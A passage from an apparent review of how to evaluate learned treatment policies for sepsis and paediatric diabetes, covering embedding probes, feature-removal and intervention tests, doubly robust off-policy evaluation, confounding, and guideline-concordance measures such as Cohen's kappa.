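For 64 coordinates and r = 0.65, this is 0.41. The penalty makes the coordinates redundant, which leaves less room for other information. Killian and colleagues observed that the penalty compressed some of the embeddings.

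Gao (2025), in *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, disputes the finding, arguing that the neural CDE was unstable in training and that the penalty helps once training is stable. On the same patients, a stable encoder led to a policy with an estimated return above 0.9, where 1 would mean that every patient survives, and an overtrained one led to a return near 0. But both encoders used the penalty, so this comparison shows the value of stable training rather than of the penalty. Gao's search over settings included a penalty of zero and selected a positive one. However, it accepted an encoder only once its average correlation with the scores had passed a threshold of at least 0.6, which an encoder without the penalty would probably never reach.

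### What earlier sepsis studies checked

Before this work, checks of state representations were less systematic. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes several. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 clusters, and its developers examined how diagnosis codes were distributed across them. If patients with heart failure concentrate in certain clusters, the state has kept some information about heart failure. But the concentration could also come from something associated with heart failure, such as age, and it doesn't show whether the policy treats those clusters differently because of heart failure.

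The developers also tested whether the clusters hold enough information to predict what happens next without the patient's earlier history. They simulated 500 patients moving between clusters and checked that the time spent in each followed the exponential curve expected of a process without memory. According to Riachi and colleagues, the simulation used the transition probabilities estimated for the clusters. A simulation built this way has no memory, so it would pass the check whether or not real patients' histories matter. Testing this would require the times that real patients spent in each cluster.

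Peng and colleagues built a 128-number embedding for a 2018 sepsis policy but, as Riachi and colleagues note, did not examine whether it correlated with severity scores, demographics or the time of measurement. Part of that policy copied the treatments of similar patients who had survived, and it recommended no treatment too often. Riachi and colleagues suspect that patients who were close together in the embedding weren't equally ill. Probing the embedding for SOFA, or simply comparing each patient's score with those of the nearest neighbours, could have tested this before anyone trained a policy.

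Some recent studies plot the embeddings instead. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) reduces patient embeddings to two dimensions and colours each point by SOFA class. The trained model's embeddings form a gradient from mild to severe, and the study sensibly includes an untrained model's plot for comparison. However, most of Killian and colleagues' penalised embeddings separated survivors from non-survivors more clearly without leading to better policies.

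### A policy that ignores blood pressure

Even a perfect probe score can't show that a policy uses a feature. Suppose a hypothetical embedding describes patients with sepsis by two numbers:

z₁ = b + l and z₂ = b − l

where b = (mean blood pressure − 75)/10 and l = lactate − 2. Lactate is a blood measurement that often rises in severe sepsis. A linear probe recovers blood pressure exactly, as 75 + 5(z₁ + z₂). Now suppose the policy recommends a vasopressor whenever z₁ − z₂ is greater than 2.

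| Patient | Blood pressure | Lactate | z₁ | z₂ | Probe's answer | Vasopressor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 55 | No |
| B | 55 | 4 | 0 | −4 | 55 | Yes |
| C | 85 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 85 | Yes |
| D | 85 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 85 | No |

Blood pressure cancels out because z₁ − z₂ = 2l, so the rule amounts to "treat if lactate is above 3". Patient A has dangerously low blood pressure and gets no vasopressor, while patient C has normal pressure and gets one. A doctor who had heard that the embedding encodes blood pressure would expect the opposite. Checking which coordinates the policy uses wouldn't show that it ignores blood pressure, because it uses both coordinates and both contain blood pressure.

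In real records, low blood pressure and high lactate tend to occur together. This policy would therefore recommend vasopressors more often for patients with low blood pressure, and a plot of its recommendations would look reassuring. The same could happen with named inputs, because a policy that received blood pressure and lactate directly could still give blood pressure a weight of zero.

### Removing a feature

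One way to test whether a model uses a feature is to delete that feature from its embedding. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model, in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions in the embedding that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. Its accuracy before any removal was about 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

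| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could find both detailed parts of speech and the starts of phrases in BERT. Removing the part-of-speech information ruined BERT's predictions, but removing the information about phrase starts made no difference. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removing the property.

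The random control is essential, since removing 585 directions at random cut accuracy to 56.5%. Random removal would do more damage in an eight-number embedding such as TS2Vec, where deleting even two or three directions removes a large part of the patient's description. Deleting one feature can also delete others that correlate with it. In the sepsis example, the removal test gives the right answer, because deleting the direction z₁ + z₂ leaves z₁ − z₂ intact and changes none of the recommendations.

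The result also depends on how one fits the probe. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how an ordinary linear probe can end up with a useless one. If one chooses axes along which the embedding's values are uncorrelated, the probe's weight on an axis is

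w = c/(v + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between that axis and the feature, v is the variance along the axis, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, an axis along which the values barely vary gets a huge weight from even a tiny accidental covariance.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model, by probing for the birth years of famous people. The probe's error was 0.07 without a penalty and 0.25 with a strong one. They then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another person's, and measured the error between the model's answer and the second person's birth decade. With the unpenalised direction, the error was 13.7, the same as with no change. With the penalised direction, it fell to 7.1. The more accurate probe had therefore found a direction that the model didn't use. Somebody who deleted only such a direction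 from a treatment policy's embedding could wrongly conclude that the policy ignores the feature. Repeating the removal until no probe succeeds, as Elazar and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, raises a laboratory value called INR, and FlatASCEND partly reproduces this effect when it simulates patients. Sainsbury and colleagues switched off the model's features associated with high INR to see whether the simulated effect shrank. In the most promising of four experiments, switching them off reduced the effect by 0.140, compared with an average of 0.055 for random sets of features. But the results for random sets varied so much that none of the four experiments gave a result outside their range. Only 21% of the features reappeared when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, so a feature that a clinician learns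 to recognise in one version may be missing from the next.

### Counting changed recommendations

With a treatment policy, one can measure use directly. For n patients, write xᵢ for the policy's input for patient i and xᵢ′ for the same input with one feature changed. The share of changed recommendations is

(number of patients for whom π(xᵢ′) ≠ π(xᵢ))/n

In the sepsis example, switching each patient's blood pressure between 55 and 85 changes none of the four recommendations, and switching lactate between 2 and 4 changes all four.

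Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, ran this kind of test on programs that play Go on a small board. A trained network turns each position into 128 numbers, and K-means sorts the positions into 64 clusters, which Pravetz calls concepts. A second policy then chooses its move from the concept alone. For each of 500 positions, Pravetz replaced the concept with five others in turn and recorded the policy's move. The move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. In the median position, four of the five replacements changed it.

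The policy had no other input, so the test was very unlikely to find that concepts don't matter. The 69.4% is how often two concepts lead to different moves. Pravetz reports an extremely small p-value, which is consistent with a comparison against a rate of 50%, but a concept with no effect would change no moves, so the baseline should be 0%. The same test would be more informative in a treatment policy with many inputs, because the result would be much less predictable.

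Pravetz also measured how much each concept mattered for winning, by replacing the policy's moves with random legal ones whenever that concept came up. The most common concept covered 33% of positions, and disrupting it reduced the win rate from 100% to 90.6%. Another covered only 15.4%, but disrupting it reduced the win rate to 51.8%. How often a state occurs is therefore a poor guide to how much the outcome depends on it. The same might be true of severe lows in a clinic, since they are rare but urgent.

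An input can pass an intervention test without being meaningful. Unlike the policy that ignores blood pressure, the Go policy depends entirely on its concepts, but these are numbered clusters without names, and which positions share a cluster varies with the random start of K-means.

A count of changes also omits their direction. If the 13-year-old's time below 70 mg/dL rises, the policy should become more likely to recommend a message about lows, but a policy that switched to a message about highs would score just as well. The tester should therefore state in advance which direction each change should take.

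The count can also miss real effects when a clinic can message only a quarter of its patients. Suppose the girl's estimated gain from a message is 3 points and the cut-off is 4. If a change in her time low reduces the estimate to 1, the policy has used the feature, but she gets no message either way. Recording the change in estimated gain as well as the change in recommendation would capture this effect.

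### Patients who could not exist

In Prism, any concept is a valid input because the policy receives no other input that could contradict it. Clinical features, however, can contradict one another if a tester changes only one of them. For example, the TIDE subset contains both TIR and a flag for TIR below 65%. If a tester lowers a patient's TIR from 70% to 60% but leaves the flag off, no real patient could have those values. A policy that relies on the flag would not respond to the change, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it ignores TIR.

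Sepsis is harder because the measurements are linked by physiology as well as arithmetic. Raising patient A's blood pressure to 85 without changing the lactate, heart rate or vasopressor dose may describe someone unlike any patient in the records. The policy will still recommend a treatment, but the recommendation may reflect how the model extrapolates rather than how the policy treats real patients.

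In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested which inputs drive predictions in intensive care. They compared three ways of removing a measurement: deleting it, replacing it with the median for all patients, and replacing it with the same patient's nearest value in time. They treat the last as the most realistic. Each method has a drawback. A missing lactate test is itself informative because doctors order the test when they are worried. Using the median may change the value drastically for one patient and not at all for another. The patient's nearest value is plausible but may be almost identical to the original, so the recommendation could stay the same even if the policy depends heavily on that measurement.

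For the diabetes policies, a tester could edit the glucose trace itself, replacing the girl's after-dinner readings from the past two weeks with her own readings from a better two-week period. The tester would then recompute the clinical features and the embeddings from the edited trace. This would keep TIR, its flag and the mean consistent with one another, and it would apply the same change to every policy, whether or not its inputs have names. Because several features would change at once, the test would show whether a policy responds to better evenings, but not whether it does so through TIR or through mean glucose.

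## Comparing how much benefit the policies are estimated to bring

A policy can respond to every clinical feature in the expected direction and still choose patients whom a message won't help. Estimates of benefit can reveal this, and they also show how much benefit is lost by using only named features. If policies built on embeddings gave patients much more time in range, a clinic might accept an opaque policy. If clinician-informed policies do at least as well, the clinic can insist on named features without reducing time in range. Neither result would show whether people can understand the policy.

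### Scoring a policy on past records

The records show what happened after the clinicians' decisions, but a learned policy would often have chosen differently. Researchers call the task of estimating its results from such data off-policy evaluation. For each patient and day, Ferstad and colleagues estimate the gain from a message of type a with a doubly robust score:

score(a) = r̂(x, a) − r̂(x, 0) + [r − r̂(x, A)] × [1{A = a}/ê(x, a) − 1{A = 0}/ê(x, 0)]

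The adjustment variables, x, are recorded facts that may have influenced both the clinician's choice and the outcome. The model r̂ predicts the change in TIR after a given action, and the model ê predicts how likely clinicians were to take that action. A is the action the clinician took, and r is the change in TIR that followed. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

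Suppose the first model predicts that the 13-year-old's TIR will rise by 5 points with a message about highs and by 2 points without one. The second model gives clinicians a 5% chance of sending her that message. They did send it, and her TIR rose by 7 points. The prediction was 2 points too low, and the score divides this error by 0.05:

5 − 2 + (7 − 5)/0.05 = 43

The message didn't add 43 points. The error counts 20 times because, for each such day with a message, there are about 19 similar days without one. If TIR rises by 2 points on average on those 19 days, as predicted, their average score is 3, and the average over all 20 days is (43 + 19 × 3)/20 = 5. This is the right answer if TIR typically rises by 7 points after such a message, since it rises by 2 without one.

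In this example, the average was right despite the wrong prediction because the probability was correct. The average would also be right with a correct prediction and a wrong probability, because the prediction's errors would average zero whatever probability the score divided them by. This is why the score is called doubly robust. If both are wrong, the average can be wrong too. With the same wrong prediction and a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.05, the score on the message day would be 23, and the average would be 4 instead of 5.

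Dividing by small probabilities makes the scores very noisy. If outcomes vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of σ, and clinicians send the message with probability p and otherwise send nothing, the correction has a standard deviation of

σ√(1/p + 1/(1 − p))

The table takes σ as 10 points of TIR.

| Probability of the message | Standard deviation of the correction | Independent days needed for a margin of ±1 point |
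|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 1,500 |
| 5% | 46 | 8,100 |
| 1% | 101 | 38,800 |

A quarter of the patient-days in the diabetes study's test group is about 16,600. If clinicians sent the recommended type of message on 1–2% of those days, the evidence about what happens afterward comes from only about 170 to 330 messages.

### The diabetes results

Ferstad and colleagues paired each of their five state representations with three descriptions of the action: the four clinical message types, four text clusters, and an indicator of whether any message was sent. They used several methods to estimate the effect of each action. Their main measure, ATT@25%, is the average score for the patients a policy selects when a quarter of all patients can be treated.

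The best policy used the TIDE subset and the clinical message types. Its ATT@25% was 6.7 (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 7.7) on the validation patients and 6.6 (5.6 to 7.6) on the test patients. The results are printed without a unit, but they must be in percentage points, because the reward is the change in TIR, and TIR is a share of time, which can't change by more than 1. A rise of 6.7 points adds about an hour and a half in range per day over the following week. Most policies with black-box representations did no better than random targeting, which means sending the message type with the highest average effect to randomly chosen patients.

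This comparison is more informative than the correlations between states and actions because it includes clinical states paired with text clusters, and embeddings paired with clinical message types. The clinical message types did significantly better than the clusters. Among the clinical states, the estimated benefit was lowest for the full list, higher for the much shorter learned subset, and highest for the TIDE subset. So using named inputs did not reduce the estimated benefit here. The shorter lists may have done better because they gave the models fewer chances to fit noise.

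Clinical features weren't enough by themselves, however. Two of the six methods for estimating effects never beat random targeting with any representation.

Some of the 6.7 points probably come from the message type rather than from choosing the right patients. Ferstad and colleagues also chart each policy's advantage over random targeting, averaged across all capacities from 0 to 100%, on an axis whose labels end at 2 points. If a policy's average advantage were 2 points and fell steadily to zero at 100% capacity, its advantage at 25% capacity would be 3 points. The other 3.7 would come from sending a message type that works well on average. That part reflects the choice of action categories, which the researchers had screened for large effects, and is little evidence of the value of the patient features.

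The measure also scores each day separately. A policy could select the same child seven days in a row, whereas clinicians rarely wrote to anyone more than once a week. The 6.7 points are therefore an estimate of the average gain from a single message, and a clinic that adopted the policy couldn't add these gains up across days.

### Whether the scoring favours the winner

The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be partly due to luck. The winning policy's result of 6.6 on the test patients is good evidence that luck explains little of its 6.7 on the validation patients. But Ferstad and colleagues report a test result only for that policy, so the gap between clinical and black-box policies was estimated entirely from the validation patients. It would have been better to score every policy on the test patients and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the best clinical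 policy and the best black-box policy, resampling whole patients and scoring both policies on each resample.

A second concern is that the adjustment variables closely resemble the winning policy's inputs. Ferstad and colleagues describe both as the information clinicians see when reviewing a patient. Suppose the outcome model exaggerates the effect of messages after a large drop in TIR, and the probability model is also wrong for these patients, so the correction doesn't remove the error. A policy that receives the drop in TIR as an input can learn the same exaggerated effect and select exactly these patients, which makes its estimated benefit too high. A policy built on TS2Vec has no direct measure of the drop, so it will probably select fewer of these patients and have its benefit overestimated by less.

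The risk is greater if the models used for scoring and the models behind the policies were trained on the same 91 patients, as the description of the data split suggests, because both could then fit the same chance patterns. Scoring all the policies several times with different adjustment variables, including the embeddings themselves, would test whether shared inputs explain the TIDE policy's lead. If the lead stayed about the same, that explanation would be unlikely.

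### What the score can't correct

Confounding occurs when something affects both the treatment and the outcome. One example in this study is regression to the mean after bad weeks, and adjusting for recent TIR removes much of that problem. Ferstad and colleagues wrongly write that the score "corrects for unmeasured confounding". Double robustness protects against a mistake in one of the two models, but only if the adjustment variables include every important confounder.

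Suppose that half of the patients with the same recorded features had the flu last week. Without a message, TIR would rise by 8 points in the patients who had the flu, as they recover, and by 2 points in the others. A message adds 2 points for everyone. The educators know who was ill, and they write to 75% of those patients and 25% of the others. Patients who get a message then gain 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 points on average, and those who don't gain 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5. Even if both models matched the recorded data perfectly, the average score would be 5 instead of the 2 points that a message actually adds.

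The error in this example is the difference in flu rates between the two groups (50 percentage points) times the difference in recovery (6 points of TIR). To produce the whole 6.7, a hidden factor as unevenly spread as the flu would have to change TIR by about 13 points. That is a lot for one cause, but several smaller causes could add up. Confounding can also make the estimate too low, as it would if educators wrote mostly to families with lasting problems, such as a failing pump.

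Clinicians seem to have used information that the adjustment variables leave out, although Ferstad and colleagues argue that these variables capture everything clinicians knew when they chose an action. In their data, 6% of messages mention a recent visit and 6% mention the patient's schedule. According to Kurtzig and colleagues, educators write their messages in the electronic health record, which is not connected to TIDE. An educator may have read there that the girl was ill or had changed schools. Ferstad and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that unmeasured confounding may remain and could bias the results. They add that only random assignment of messages could rule it out.

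The researchers checked one possible source of bias, which is glucose history from before the two weeks they adjusted for. A patient whose time in range (TIR) is 52% for a week will probably recover if it is usually 70%, but probably won't improve much if it is usually 52%. When they also adjusted for one or two more weeks of history, including whether the patient had received messages, the estimates for policies with the TIDE subset and clinical message types fell slightly but stayed well above the estimates for random targeting.

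Ferstad and colleagues say that the drop could be noise. A drop would also be expected if the original estimates included some regression to the mean. Even with two more weeks of glucose history, there may be too little data to establish a child's usual level, and a longer history still wouldn't include what an educator had learned from the family. The check also covered only the TIDE subset, so it can't show whether longer histories would narrow the gap with the embeddings.

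### Evidence from the review schedule

*Smart Start* (Ferstad, Prahalad and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same clinic, is less exposed to the bias from educators writing after bad weeks. It used data from 95 patients in their second year of remote monitoring, when educators reviewed each patient only one week in four. If the schedule determined which weeks they reviewed, those weeks should be no worse than the others, so comparing reviewed weeks with unreviewed ones avoids most of the bias.

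The researchers used these weeks to simulate trials of four ways to choose patients for review. The most effective way was to rank patients by expected gain, calculated from the chance that an educator would write and how much the patient's TIR had improved after messages in the first year. Its estimated effect was twice that of an unoptimised programme. The chart of estimated effects only goes up to 3 points of TIR, well below 6.7.

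The two figures measure different things, because a review doesn't always lead to a message. Educators sent messages in 648 of the 1,106 reviewed weeks, or 59%. If reviews help only through messages, an effect of 3 points per review means about 5 points per message. The effect per message would be smaller if the chosen patients were more likely than average to get a message. The 6.7 points also apply to a different group of patients and to specific types of message, so a higher figure is possible. *Smart Start* states that its results are not meant to estimate causal effects. Still, the lower figure comes from a comparison with less confounding, which is a reason to suspect that 6.7 is too high.

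### Would better glucose encoders change the result?

The diabetes study used embeddings from general-purpose methods, and researchers have since built encoders specifically for glucose traces. Li, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *GlucoFM*, trained one on 109,066 hours of readings from 477 people. It records the time of day and separates slow trends from short-term changes, so it could in principle distinguish highs after dinner from highs after breakfast, which the TIDE subset can't do. On a measure of precision and recall, it scored an average of 4.1 points higher than the best earlier glucose model across seven tasks, such as identifying insulin resistance.

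The diabetes study had plenty of readings, but they lacked variety because they came from so few people. Its 91 training patients provided up to 1.6 million hours of data, or 19 million readings, about 15 times as much as GlucoFM used. *From Glucose Patterns to Health Outcomes* (2024) describes another glucose model, GluFormer, trained on more than 10 million readings from 10,812 mostly non-diabetic people. Because the diabetes study had so many readings, a stronger encoder might do better with the same data, and one trained on more people might do better still.

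But a better description of glucose doesn't necessarily lead to better treatment decisions. *A pretrained transformer model for decoding individual glucose dynamics* reports that the embeddings of its model, CGMformer, agree only moderately with time in range (TIR). A policy built on such an embedding could have trouble recovering TIR precisely, which matters in the diabetes study because the reward is the change in TIR. Li and colleagues tested whether their encoder could classify patients and predict glucose after meals, but neither task shows who would benefit from a message.

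The number of messages is a tighter limit. The training patients received about 3,700, and most are of the vague "other" type. A pretrained encoder could describe each patient better, but it would add no examples of what happens after a message about highs. More messages from more clinics would help both kinds of policy, and would probably help embeddings more because embeddings start without clinical knowledge.

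### Results from larger hospital datasets

Hospital records cover many more patients, but the results still depend on how researchers use the embeddings. In *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They used two sizes of ETHOS, a model pretrained on sequences of coded medical events. The table gives AUROC percentages.

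| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the model's embedding | 62.0 | 63.7 |
| Pretrained model, simulating each patient's future | 73.9 | 74.9 |
| Same model, fine-tuned for the task with reinforcement learning | 75.2 | 76.4 |

Gradient-boosted decision trees trained on counts of the codes in each record scored 71.6. The full pretrained model did better, but a regression on the embedding alone did much worse. Decision trees can fit more complicated patterns than the regression, which may explain part of that gap. Ferstad and colleagues also used fixed embeddings as inputs to separate models, so their comparison may understate what a fully trained network could do. These models predict outcomes rather than choose treatments.

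Embeddings can also add to named features instead of replacing them. Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, learned policies for setting ventilators in intensive care. Their basic state contained measurements such as heart rate and blood oxygen. They added embeddings of clinicians' notes to this state, after separating new text from text copied from earlier notes. The resulting policies had higher estimated value than policies learned without notes or with unseparated notes, under four methods of off-policy evaluation.

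That is a reason not to rely on named measurements alone, at least where notes record facts the measurements miss. Notes could also help with confounding. In the diabetes clinic, they might record the flu, and the evaluation could then adjust for it.

*medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) relies on a learned state throughout. Its model learns how a patient's condition changes, simulates possible futures and trains a policy partly on these simulations. The paper reports estimated falls in mortality, compared with clinicians, of 11.19% for sepsis and 5.83% for ventilation. So with enough patients, black-box states can lead to policies with large estimated benefits. But all the data are retrospective, so confounding could affect these figures too. Clinical knowledge also enters through the rewards, which for sepsis include organ failure scores and lactate. Encoders can also differ greatly,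 as the spread in Killian and colleagues' sepsis results showed, so a poor result for one embedding can't rule out all of them.

### How reliable are estimates for long treatments?

Estimates for a sequence of decisions are even less certain than those for a single message. A common method gives each patient's outcome a weight w, which is a product with one factor per decision:

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ)/π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

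Each factor in a patient's weight is the probability of the clinicians' action under the new policy π, divided by its probability under the clinicians' own behaviour policy π_b. If every factor were 1.2, the weight would be about 6 after ten decisions and about 2 million after eighty. A few patients can then dominate the estimate. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how many patients contribute in practice.

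*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* shows how serious this is. The study used 18,377 intensive-care stays of up to 80 hours, held back about 2,760 for testing, and capped the weights to limit the problem. The table shows policies trained and tested at the same interval between decisions, using one fixed estimate of the clinicians' behaviour. Survival under the clinicians was 94.1%.

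| Time between decisions | Estimated survival (95% interval) | Effective number of stays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% (93.5–97.9) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 95.2% (92.6–97.1) | 81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9% (92.5–96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 94.1% (92.0–95.7) | 306 |

The highest estimate has the smallest effective sample of patients, and every interval includes the clinicians' own result. When the researchers compared candidate policies on validation data, estimated survival was close to 100% for the policies with the smallest effective samples. Anyone using such estimates to choose a state representation could easily pick the one with the least reliable estimate. The diabetes study considers one decision at a time, so it avoids multiplying weights across decisions.

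### Has anyone tried the learned diabetes policy?

No published study appears to have tested the learned policy on new patients. In March 2026, Kurtzig and colleagues still described TIDE as using guideline thresholds to rank patients. They also noted that there are few ways to monitor the effects of algorithm-directed care as it happens.

The clinic tested its care programme prospectively in Study 1 (Prahalad, Scheinker and colleagues). *Sustained HbA1c Improvements Over 36 Months in Youth* (Prahalad, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reported lasting improvements in HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over about three months. The programme combined early glucose monitors, tighter targets and remote review, so its success can't show whether a learned ranking would beat the thresholds. A trial registry entry for the follow-on programme, reproduced in Veeva's *4t sustainability program*, lists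 a single group of 5,000 participants who receive standard monitoring and remote review, and no group whose care depends on a learned policy.

*Smart Start* outlines a suitable trial. Each week, the policy would select patients, and the clinic would randomly assign half of them to a review. Random assignment would balance hidden facts, such as whether a patient had the flu, between the two groups on average. In the simulations, a year-long trial needed 15 patients a week for a 90% chance of a significant result when the best ranking was used to select them, compared with 105 when they were selected at random.

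Such a trial would show whether reviewing the selected patients helps them. To compare a clinician-informed policy with a black-box one, the clinic could randomly choose which policy's list to use each week. That would take many more patients, because the difference between the two policies is probably smaller than that between a review and no review. If it were a third as large, the trial would need about nine times as many observations.

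## Checking the policy against clinical guidelines

A trial of the learned diabetes policy would need many patients, but comparing its recommendations with clinical guidelines needs only existing records. Guidelines draw on trials and expert judgement that the policy's training data lack, so a recommendation that contradicts one deserves a closer look. The usual term for the degree of agreement is guideline concordance. A fair check of it has four steps:

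1. Before looking at the policy's recommendations, turn each relevant guideline statement into a prediction that the policy could fail.
2. Choose the patients for the test, including enough whose treatment should change.
3. Measure how often the policy agrees, and count separately the cases in which the guideline gives no answer.
4. Have clinicians review the disagreements without knowing which recommendation came from the policy.

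The predictions have to come before the results because almost any pattern looks sensible afterwards. For example, if a policy favoured patients with high TIR, somebody could justify it by arguing that their families are the most able to follow advice.

### Turning guidelines into predictions

The Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) publishes the current guideline for adults with sepsis, the *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026). It contains 129 statements, 46 of them new. The panel marks stronger statements with "recommend" and weaker ones with "suggest", and usually rates the certainty of the evidence. The table shows what some of these statements imply for a policy that doses fluids and vasopressors. Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure, in mmHg.

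| Statement | Certainty | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for a pressure of 65 at first in septic shock | Moderate | The policy gives more vasopressor if pressure stays well below 65 |
| Aim for 60–65 in patients aged 65 or older | Low | At a pressure of 69, it lowers the dose for a 75-year-old but not for a 50-year-old |
| Give at least 30 mL/kg of fluid in the first three hours | Low | It gives a 70 kg patient about 2.1 L |
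| After that, use either liberal or restrictive fluids | Low | None |
| Start with norepinephrine rather than dopamine | High | None, if the policy merges the drugs |
| Don't use starches as fluids | High | None, if the policy merges the fluids |

The 50-year-old needs no change because the panel accepts pressures within about 5 mmHg of the target.

The AI Clinician's action categories would make several of these predictions hard to test. A recommendation at its top fluid level could mean 600 mL or the full 2.1 L. Its grid also merges the different vasopressors and fluids, so the two statements with high certainty cannot be tested. Most of the remaining statements concern how much to give and when, and the evidence for those is weaker.

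The targets in diabetes guidelines identify patients who are doing badly rather than those a message would help most. Ferstad and colleagues therefore had to derive their predictions partly from other clinical knowledge.

### The diabetes plots

They expected larger gains from a message for patients with lower TIR, a larger drop in TIR since the week before, higher mean glucose or no insulin pump. They then plotted the estimated gain from each patient's best message against these four factors. The policy built on clinician-informed representations matched all four expectations. The black-box policy contradicted the three about glucose, giving priority to patients with higher TIR, smaller drops and lower mean glucose. The clinician-informed policy therefore favours patients like the 13-year-old, whose TIR fell by 18 points to 52%, while the black-box policy gives them low priority.

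This looks like four separate successes, but the three glucose measures overlap. When a patient spends more time high, TIR falls and mean glucose rises together. The weekly change overlaps with TIR too. If TIR varies equally in both weeks and has a correlation of r between them, its correlation with the change since the week before is

√((1 − r)/2)

For r = 0.8, this is 0.32. A policy that used only current TIR would therefore probably show the expected slope in all three glucose plots. If each plot were equally likely to slope either way, four independent plots would all slope as expected one time in 16. If the three glucose plots were always right or wrong together, the chance would be one in four.

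The same overlap makes the black-box policy's three reversals look more like one fault than three. That fault could be partly noise. Most black-box policies did no better than random targeting, and a noisy ranking will still slope one way or the other. Retraining the policy on resampled patients would show whether the slopes stay reversed.

Some of the expectations also follow from the reward. Ferstad and colleagues reason that a clinically aligned policy should focus on high glucose because TIR is the reward and highs affect it more than lows do. A policy trained to raise TIR would likely do that whether or not the reward captures good care. TIR is also capped at 100%, so a patient at 95% can gain at most 5 points. The plot for weekly drops has a further weakness, because a policy that mistook regression to the mean for a benefit of messages would show the same slope.

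The plots don't show low glucose, although two of TIDE's four flags concern it. Suppose one patient has a TIR of 60% and is high the rest of the time, while another has a TIR of 88%, with 6% of readings high and 6% below 70 mg/dL, including 2% below 54. TIDE would flag both. The first patient could gain up to 40 points of TIR, but the second could gain at most 12, only 6 of them from eliminating lows, so a policy that maximises TIR will tend to give the second patient low priority. Ferstad and colleagues argue that lows are often emergencies that need immediate help, and that glucose monitors sound alarms for them. That may be a good reason to handle lows outside the policy, but a clinic would need to see how the policy ranks such patients before deciding whether alarms are enough.

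The expectation about pumps rests on evidence that pump users manage their TIR better. It may well be right, but the guidelines have changed. The American Diabetes Association (2025) released the current edition of its standards on 8 December 2025. According to the American College of Physicians' summary, *ADA's Standards of Care for 2026 released* (2025), the standards no longer set treatment prerequisites for starting a pump or automated insulin delivery. In the study, 199 of the 281 patients used a pump at some point. For one of the other 82, the best next step now might be a pump rather than another message, and none of the policy's four message types is specific to starting one.

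### Agreement without understanding

The plots measure alignment, meaning how well a policy's recommendations fit what clinicians think is right. Ferstad and colleagues conclude from them that the clinician-informed policy is interpretable and the black-box policy is not. But they drew the same plots for both policies, and the plots show that the black-box policy puts patients with higher TIR first. The plots reveal this fault but don't make the policy's calculations easier to follow.

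Interpretability and agreement with clinical guidelines are separate properties. Anyone can read the rule "Message the patients with the highest TIR," but it would fail the guideline check. A large neural network that had learned to copy TIDE's flags from 4,032 raw readings could pass the check, even though nobody could work through its calculations.

If a policy nearly always follows the guideline, an educator who knows the guideline can predict most of the policy's recommendations without knowing anything else about it. But her predictions will fail where the policy departs from the guideline, which is where she most needs to understand it.

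### When most patients need no change

The simplest measure of concordance is the share of cases in which the policy and the guideline agree, but it can be very misleading. If the guideline calls for no change in 90 of 100 cases, a policy that never changes treatment scores 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the policy's recommendations were shuffled at random among the cases. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the policy that never changes treatment, pₑ is also 90%, so kappa is 0. The table compares this policy with two other hypothetical policies on the same 100 cases, ten of which need a change.

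| Policy | Changes recommended | Of these, correct | Agreement | Kappa | Needed changes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| B | 10 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 50% |
| C | 14 | 8 | 92% | 0.62 | 80% |

Policy C agrees with the guideline only slightly more often than policy A, yet it finds eight of the ten patients who need a change. The last column is the easiest for a clinician to use, as long as it comes with the number of false alarms (six for policy C). Kappa is harder to compare across studies because it depends on the mix of patients. If half of the patients needed a change and policy C made errors at the same rates, its kappa would rise to 0.73. Basic kappa also counts every disagreement equally, but a weighted version can penalise a dose recommendation that is four levels off more than one that is one level off.

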